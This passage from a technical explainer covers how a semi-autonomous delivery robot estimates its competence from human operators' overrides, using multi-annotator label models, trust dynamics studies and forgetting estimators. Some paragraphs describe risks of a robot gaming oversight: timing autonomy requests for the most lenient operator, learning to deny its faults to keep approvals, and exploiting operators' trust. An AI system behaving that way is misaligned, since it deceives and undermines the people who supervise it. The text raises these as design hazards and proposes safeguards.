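Here π is the estimated share of unacceptable attempts. *U* is the probability of the operators' responses if the attempt is unacceptable, which is the product of 1 − *m* for each operator who would step in and *m* for each who wouldn't. *V* is the probability of the same responses if the attempt is acceptable, which is the product of *f* for each operator who would step in and 1 − *f* for each who wouldn't.

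In an invented example, A, B and C each watch the same 100 recordings and mark the ones where they would step in.

| Who would step in | Recordings | P(unacceptable) after one round | Final P(unacceptable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Only A | 2 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Only B | 20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Only C | 2 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
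| B and C | 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| All three | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first guesses come from a majority vote, by which 26 recordings are unacceptable and 74 acceptable. B would step in alone at 20 of the 74, so B's first estimated rate of needless overrides is 20/74, or 0.27. A would let 10 of the 26 pass, which gives a miss rate of 0.38. The final estimates are:

| Operator | Needless overrides, *f* | Missed overrides, *m* |
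|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The method gives the operators' objections different weights. An objection from B alone has little effect, while one from C alone outweighs both colleagues. But C's influence is based on only two recordings where C would step in alone, so a designer shouldn't rely on a figure like 0.82 without more data.

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model ignores how difficult each case is. An extension called GLAD adds this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

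P(correct response) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

where α is the rater's ability and β is higher for easier cases. An operator with an ability of 2 is right 95 percent of the time when β is 1.5, but only 55 percent of the time when β is 0.1. Disagreement over a borderline door therefore counts less against an operator than disagreement over an obvious one.

### Why live events aren't enough

These methods need several people to judge the same case, but a delivery robot usually has one operator at a time. With only one response per event, Dawid and Skene's method starts by treating that response as correct. Every operator, including A and B, then gets an estimated error rate of zero, and further iterations don't change these results.

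The difficulty is a lack of information, so a better algorithm wouldn't remove it. Three operators who judge the same recordings can produce eight response patterns, as in the table. Their shares must add up to 1, which leaves seven independent figures to estimate seven unknowns: π and two error rates for each operator. Two operators produce only three independent figures for five unknowns. A designer therefore needs at least three operators per recording, or outside knowledge of some of the correct answers.

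*CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a partial remedy for cases with few labels: treat a classifier's prediction for every case as one more annotator's label. The robot could do this with the classifier that forecasts its operators' responses. However, that classifier would have learned mostly from A, who works most of the shifts, so its predictions would tend to match A's responses and make B's objections look like errors.

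Having several operators judge recordings of past attempts is safer. The tunnel study used this design, and so did Zhang and colleagues when they measured the timing of interventions. An operator can judge 100 attempts of 20 seconds each in just over half an hour. The recordings should include attempts that nobody overrode, because otherwise the operators can't identify missed overrides. Each operator should judge the recordings without seeing the others' answers.

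Overrides also cut attempts short, so if B took over after 5 seconds, nobody can tell whether A would have stepped in at 15 seconds. The designer can use recordings from the more patient operator's shifts, or continue the attempt in simulation, as the researchers did for the tunnel robot.

Replays also differ from live supervision. Someone judging a short recording will probably miss less than someone halfway through a shift, and pressing a button takes less effort than running to a robot. A replay is therefore better for comparing operators' judgements than for estimating how often each will override in practice.

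### Mistakes and different standards

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every case has one correct label, so in the example it counts nearly all of B's 20 lone objections as mistakes. But B may expect more failures from the robot than the other operators do, or may be less willing to accept the same risk.

Once repeated viewings have ruled out slips, a designer can ask each operator how likely the robot is to damage something in each recording, as well as whether they would step in.

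If A puts the chance at 1 percent and B at 20 percent, they disagree about the robot, and a record of outcomes can show who is closer to the truth. In the tunnel study, some experienced participants held back from intervening because they thought the robot might recover by itself. Novices can learn this kind of belief from experience or training.

Now suppose both put the chance of damage at 5 percent, and B would step in but A wouldn't. Under Heckerman and colleagues' rule for acting on an uncertain hypothesis, this can happen without either making a mistake. If a needless override loses 1 point and a justified one gains 9, the operator should step in when the chance of damage exceeds 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If a justified override gains 49, the threshold is 2 percent. A may be applying the first threshold and B the second. In that case, more training in what the robot can do won't make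 them agree, and no number of successful door openings will prove B wrong. They disagree about how bad a damaged door is, and the organisation that runs the robot has to decide that.

Averaging the two operators' responses would set it by accident, according to how many shifts each works. A designer also should not correct B's override rate for "noise" in this case, because this would remove a real objection from the estimate.

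### Planning for the operator on duty

In the basic competence-aware system, competence depends on one operator's pattern of responses, so a robot with two operators can have two different competences at the same door. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) addresses this with the contextual competence-aware system. Basich's thesis, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, describes the model as covering several different operators whose states, such as tiredness, change at random. The robot's competence then depends on the operator and the operator's state as well as on the situation.

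In the notation used earlier, this amounts to adding an input *o*, for who is on duty and what state they are in:

λ(σ | *s*, *o*, *l*, *a*, *l′*) and χ(*s*, *o*, *a*)

The original system is a special case of the extended system, with one operator who is always in the same state. According to the thesis, the extended system keeps the original's theoretical guarantees and can represent strictly more situations.

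Knowing which operator is on duty can change the delivery robot's route. A supervised attempt at the door has a cost of 1.5 with A on duty and 5.5 with B. If a detour has a cost of 3, the robot should use the door on A's shifts and take the detour on B's. With a pooled forecast of 2.3, it would use the door every time.

The robot needs more responses to get this benefit, because the original convergence proof requires responses in every cell and the new input multiplies the number of cells. Four operators with two states each would turn the 200 cells for one intersection into 1,600. Partial pooling would reduce the number of responses the robot needs but bring back some of the error from treating different people as alike.

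The robot also needs to identify the operator on duty. A login is the simplest solution, but the robot could instead infer who it is from the operator's responses. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of inference in a planner that chooses which operator, human or automatic, takes control at each step. The planner can't observe an operator's skill or alertness directly, so it updates its estimate from what happens while that operator is in control.

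The same reasoning works for A and B. Before any response, the probability that B is on duty is 0.2. An override is nine times as likely from B as from A, so one override raises the probability to 0.69. Five attempts without an override lower it from 0.2 to below 0.02.

Costen and colleagues also object that Basich and colleagues' 2020 work assumes a perfect human driver, so that handing over control is always safe. The results for novices in the tunnel study support this objection. A robot with several operators should estimate how well each does the job, as well as how often each objects. Otherwise, it may leave a heavy door to someone who is worse at opening it than the robot is.

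Distinguishing between operators creates a new risk when the robot can choose whom or when to ask. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* lists Mahmud and colleagues' system among those in which the robot initiates changes in its level of autonomy. A planner that minimises expected cost will choose A over B as a supervisor, because A overrides less. If it can also time its requests for new levels of autonomy, it will tend to make them on A's shifts. The most lenient operator would then set the limits for everyone, even if no designer intended it. To prevent this, a designer can take the choice of operator away from the planner, or require that requests for a new level go to the person named in the written standard.

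## When operators or the robot change over time

A robot that correctly identifies the operator on duty can still make bad forecasts, because the same person may respond differently in June than in January, and the robot may have changed too. The estimates described so far weight last year's responses the same as yesterday's, so they adjust slowly to either change.

### Four changes and their traces

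| Change | Trace in the log | What to compare override rates by |
|---|---|---|
| The operator learns what the robot can do | A gradual shift that levels off, and starts again with each new operator | Number of attempts the operator has watched |
| Trust rises or falls after successes and failures | A cluster of overrides after a failure, thinning out as successes follow | Attempts since the last failure |
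| The operator tires during a shift | A pattern that repeats every working day | Hours since the shift began |
| Engineers update the robot | A step on the same date for every operator | Software version |

These traces can overlap. In the invented log, Friday's override at the crosswalk was the first entry under software version 3.2. The new version may cross roads badly, or operator B may have been startled by an unfamiliar movement. A record of outcomes, such as near misses and crossing times, would help distinguish these explanations.

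Operator fatigue can make a robot look more competent by lowering the override rate. Suppose a fifth of the robot's attempts at a door are unacceptable. With the error rates used earlier for an attentive operator, 0.05 for needless overrides and 0.3 for missed ones, the override rate is 0.18. If the operator watches only half the time by late afternoon, the rate falls to 0.09. The robot then appears to meet the 0.15 threshold, even though it hasn't become any better at opening doors since the morning.

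### Do responses settle?

Basich and colleagues expect an operator's responses to settle if the robot's abilities stay fixed. They stated this as a fact in 2020 but called it a reasonable assumption in 2022. Their simulations don't test it, because the simulated operators followed fixed rules.

Studies of trust give the assumption some support. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, analysed ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 tasks. Most people's ratings moved around at first and then steadied. The model that Guo and Yang fitted resembles the Beta estimate of an override rate, except that successes and failures have different weights:

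trust = (*a* + *w*ₛ × successes) / (*a* + *b* + *w*ₛ × successes + *w*_f × failures)

Here *a* and *b* stand for the person's attitude beforehand, and *w*ₛ and *w*_f for the weight of one success and one failure. For most participants a failure weighed more. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust approaches

*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

If a failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success, trust settles at 0.78 for a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time and at 0.48 for one that succeeds 70 percent of the time.

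An operator's trust can take a long time to settle, and some people's trust may never settle. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people complete 100 trials with a threat detector that was right 62 to 70 percent of the time. For 91 participants, trust followed the model closely, but someone with that group's average parameters would still need about 170 trials to get halfway from their initial trust to the final level. Another 25 distrusted the detector throughout, and the remaining 14 had trust that kept fluctuating.

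A questionnaire is unlikely to identify the fluctuating operators reliably in advance. Chung and Yang trained a decision tree that predicted a person's group from seven personal characteristics with 70 percent accuracy. Always guessing the largest group would be right as often across the whole sample, though it would never identify anyone in the two smaller groups.

The assumption fails if the robot keeps learning, because the level where trust settles depends on the robot's reliability. Suppose an operator has watched 500 tasks at 70 percent reliability, and an update raises it to 90 percent. Under the model, ignoring the operator's initial attitude, trust would take about 630 more tasks to move halfway to its new level. People who have been told about an update may adjust faster. Guo and Yang list constant ability among their model's limitations and call for tests with robots that improve.

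It also fails if operators rotate. Suppose every new operator overrides 40 percent of the first 20 attempts they watch and 5 percent after that. With a single operator, the overall override rate drops to about 7 percent after 400 attempts. If a new operator takes over every 40 attempts, the rate stays at about 23 percent however long the robot works. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, which makes such a pattern plausible.

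### Trust in a delivery robot, trial by trial

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) is the empirical study closest to the delivery robot. Participants in an online hospital simulation had to get medicine to patients' rooms while also doing a counting task. In each of 60 trials, they either sent a robot on its own or steered it by remote control. On its own, the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, and after a failure it gave an explanation, an apology or a denial. The analysis covers 16 people.

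The researchers assumed that trust is either high or low, and inferred it from people's choices. With high trust, people sent the robot on every simple delivery and 91 percent of complex ones. With low trust, they sent it on 51 and 46 percent. The robot was equally reliable on both kinds. The model also gives the probability that trust changes after each event:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
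|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| It fails and denies responsibility | 0.88 | 0 |
| It fails and explains briefly | 0.83 | 0 |
| It fails and explains at length | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| It fails, apologises and promises to improve | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| The person steers by hand | 0.14 | 0 |

The last row shows how low trust can persist. People with low trust steer by hand about half the time, and while they do, they see no robot successes that could restore their trust.

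Even with a fixed robot and operator, responses come in runs. If every delivery is simple and a long explanation follows every failure, an operator who follows the model steers about 20 percent of deliveries by hand in the long run, which is above the 0.15 threshold. If the operator's choices were independent, the chance of sending the robot 18 times in a row would be 2 percent. Because high trust lasts for about 15 trials on average, the chance is actually about 27 percent. The 18 trials needed for an upper bound below 0.15 could therefore all come from one period of high trust. Spreading them over several weeks would be safer than collecting them in an afternoon.

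By the study's own scoring, high trust in the robot was misplaced. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100. On average, sending the robot was worth 12.5 points, compared with 30 for steering by hand. Denial preserved high trust best, so a robot rewarded for approvals could learn to deny its own faults. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive.

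Failures also had large effects on trust in other experiments. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (2025), average trust in a robot delivering construction materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, fell to 57.0 after a failure and returned to 65.6 after an apology. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) studied 75 people using a decision aid and found that the aid's errors reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. An operator may likewise react more strongly to a failed door opening that breaks a package than to one that only wastes time.

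These studies measure trust or the choice to use a robot, not overrides. Lower trust would presumably lead to more refusals, but its effect on overrides is less certain because there is evidence that people may correct a competent robot more readily than a poor one.

### Estimators that forget

A designer who expects change can give old responses less weight. The simplest method is a *sliding window*, which counts only the most recent *W* trials in a cell. The window must hold at least 18 trials, all without an override, to give an upper bound below 0.15. The drawback is that an override counts fully for 18 trials and then not at all.

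*Exponential discounting* reduces the weight of old trials gradually. Before adding each new trial, the robot multiplies its totals by a discount γ slightly below 1:

*K* ← γ*K* + *x*

*N* ← γ*N* + 1

Here *x* is 1 for an override and 0 otherwise. *K* replaces the number of overrides in the Beta estimate and *N* the number of trials. The uniform prior stays at full strength. However long the robot works, *N* never exceeds 1 / (1 − γ), so a discount of 0.95 leaves the weight of at most 20 trials. This puts a limit on how certain the robot can become:

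| Discount per trial | Maximum weight, in trials | Lowest possible 95% upper bound | Trials until a response counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.24 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.13 | 14 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.057 | 34 |
| 0.983 | 59 | 0.049 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.029 | 69 |

With a discount of 0.95, the robot can get below the 0.15 threshold but never below the 0.05 threshold, even if nobody overrides it again. Getting below 0.05 requires a discount of about 0.983 or higher.

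Forgetting also makes the test harder to pass. With a discount of 0.95, the robot needs 41 trials without an override to bring the bound below 0.15, instead of 18, because the earliest trials count for less by then. An override at that point raises the bound to about 0.21, and it takes around 30 more trials without an override to bring it back below 0.15. An operator who overrides 5 percent of attempts by mistake goes that long without an override only about a fifth of the time, so even a good robot would usually fail the test.

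Discounting older attempts lets the estimate react faster to change. Suppose an operator has overridden 20 of 400 attempts, and an update then raises the true override rate from 0.05 to 0.30. On average, the estimate takes about 267 more attempts to reach 0.15 with an ordinary count, about 30 with a discount of 0.983, and about 10 with a discount of 0.95. The right discount depends on how often the operator or robot changes. If engineers update the robot every 50 attempts, an estimate that discounts slowly will mostly reflect earlier versions.

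Discounting by trial also misses changes at places the robot rarely visits. If it uses a door twice a year, 20 trials span a decade. Discounting by day solves this because old responses lose weight even when no new ones arrive. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a response has half its original weight after 69 days, and the estimate for an unvisited door gradually returns to the prior.

*Change-point detection* keeps all the data until it finds evidence of a sudden change, then discards the data from before the change. A common version keeps a running score that can't fall below zero. To watch for a rise in the override rate from 0.05 to 0.30, the robot adds ln(0.30 / 0.05), or 1.79, after an override and subtracts 0.31 after an attempt without one. It raises an alarm when the score passes a limit such as 5. Three overrides in four attempts would be enough, as would four in eleven. If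 the rate really does rise to 0.30, the alarm takes about 15 attempts on average. While the rate stays at 0.05, false alarms are at least 148 attempts apart on average, provided the responses are independent. An operator who temporarily trusts the robot less could trigger an alarm sooner.

Change-point detection suits sudden changes and discounting suits gradual ones, but neither suits fatigue. An estimator that discounts old feedback quickly enough to follow an operator through one shift will start the next morning with the previous evening's override rate, even though the operator has rested. Hours on shift should be a feature in the feedback profile so that the model can account for fatigue directly. With any constant discount, the competence-aware system also loses its convergence guarantee, because the estimate keeps fluctuating however much data the robot collects.

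### Following an operator's hidden state

Hours on shift are only a rough guide to tiredness, since people tire at different rates. Costen and colleagues' planner instead infers an operator's hidden state, such as alert or tired, from results, and uses a separate model of performance for each state.

Their first experiment simulated a drone that had to take a good photo at each of four places while using as little petrol as possible. An alert operator got a good photo 90 percent of the time, a tired one 30 percent and the autopilot 60 percent. Suppose the planner assigns an 80 percent probability to the operator being alert. After one bad photo, that probability falls to 36 percent, because a tired operator is seven times as likely to take one. The operator's chance of a good photo is then 52 percent, so the autopilot is the better choice for the next attempt. But the planner gets no new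 evidence about the operator while the autopilot is in control, so one unlucky photo could lead it to stop using an alert operator.

Over 2,000 simulations, this planner used less petrol than one that assumed the operator would tire after a fixed number of tasks. The savings were at most about 5 percent when both planners had the correct average number of tasks before fatigue. They were much larger when both assumed an average of seven tasks but the operator tired sooner, because the fixed rule kept giving control to a tired person while the planner with a hidden state used the bad photos to detect fatigue.

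The second experiment used the computer game Angry Birds. Two programs, one skilled and one unskilled, stood in for a human player, and the planner had to infer during each game which one was playing. It did better than a planner with a single average model when either program was reasonably likely. When the program was known in advance, the two planners performed similarly. Starting the planner with the wrong proportion of skilled players did not significantly change its performance.

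No people took part in either experiment, and the planner had accurate models of every state. For Angry Birds, Costen and colleagues built these models from 150 games by each program. An employer would find it harder to collect similar data, because it would have to come from operators known to be tired. The method also tracks how well an operator performs, whereas the feedback profile requires the rate at which the operator objects. Approvals and overrides could serve as evidence instead of performance, as they did for identifying the operator on duty. Basich and colleagues suggest a similar model of the operator's state to capture fatigue and frustration from repeated changes of level.

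A robot that tracks its operator's trust could exploit it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) describes a vehicle that plans how its lane merging will shape a driver's beliefs over repeated encounters, and reports that planners that ignore this effect perform worse over time. A delivery robot that planned this way could wait to request more autonomy until just after a run of successes. Designers can prevent this by keeping the trust estimate out of the rule for when to ask.

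### When the robot itself improves

A learning robot can improve so much within hours that earlier labels no longer describe its competence. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including moving a ring from one place to another. The arm had three controllers: a policy that learned by trial and error, a correction that steered the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a program written for the task. A learned scheduler chose among them, and a person could still take over for safety.

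On the ring task, the learned policy controlled the robot 35.78 percent of the time early in training and 90.51 percent by the end. Over the same period, its success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88.33 percent. Training took 131 minutes, the longest of the five tasks. An override from the first half hour would be almost useless for estimating the robot's competence at the end of training.

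If the scheduler always chose the reliable helpers, it would collect no evidence that the learned policy had improved, a problem much like that of a starved cell. Lin and colleagues therefore reserved short periods in which the learned policy had to work unassisted. The policy passed if it made enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. Repeated passes lengthened the periods, while straying or a safety stop shortened them. Success with help did not count as evidence that the policy could work alone.

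The policy's share of control is a poor measure of competence by itself, since the policy had over a third of the control while still failing every test. Some of the later rise probably came from the longer test periods, when the scheduler did not allocate control. The researchers didn't test the system without these periods, so how much they contributed is unknown. Because software allocated control the rest of the time, the result doesn't show that a human operator would extend trust at the same pace.

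### Updates and re-checks

The delivery robot's log already has a column for the software version. Designers should also record what each update changed, and any new hardware such as a different gripper, so that they can tell which labels still apply. For example, they have good reason to doubt the existing data on doors after installing a new door controller, but little reason to doubt it after installing a new crosswalk detector.

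After an update that affects an action, the designer can keep the old estimate but reduce its weight. Suppose the robot made 100 supervised attempts at a door under the old version without an override, which gives an upper bound of 0.03. If each old attempt counts as a tenth of a trial, the bound rises to 0.24, and the robot needs eight new attempts without an override to bring it below 0.15. If each counted as half a trial, the bound would be only 0.06, still below 0.15, so the update would not affect the decision. The weight should therefore be small, or zero, when the update could have introduced a new kind of failure.

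Gated exploration never removes a level, so the designer also needs a rule that returns a door to supervision whenever the door's upper bound rises above the threshold. The robot must recalculate the value of one more response too. Otherwise, its stopping rule will keep it at the levels it chose for the old version.

Promoted situations need supervised re-checks even when no update has occurred, since unsupervised work produces few labels or none. A re-check brings a person back to watch, whereas the scheduler in Lin and colleagues' system took help away during test periods to see what the robot could do. Sensible times for a re-check are after a software update, the arrival of a new operator or a recorded failure, and at a fixed interval such as every three months.

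Nine supervised attempts make a reasonable re-check at an ordinary door. If the true override rate has risen to 30 percent, the re-check has a 96 percent chance of including at least one override. But an operator who overrides 5 percent of attempts by mistake will also override at least once in 37 percent of re-checks. Requiring two overrides before the door returns to supervision cuts these false alarms to 7 percent and still catches 80 percent of real rises to 30 percent. Where a mistake could injure someone, one override should be enough to return the door to supervision.

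The nine attempts should be spread over different days and hours, including the end of a shift. Otherwise the results may reflect one operator's mood on one afternoon. An operator who hasn't watched the robot for months may also judge it by what an older version did, so it helps to demonstrate the current version before the re-check.
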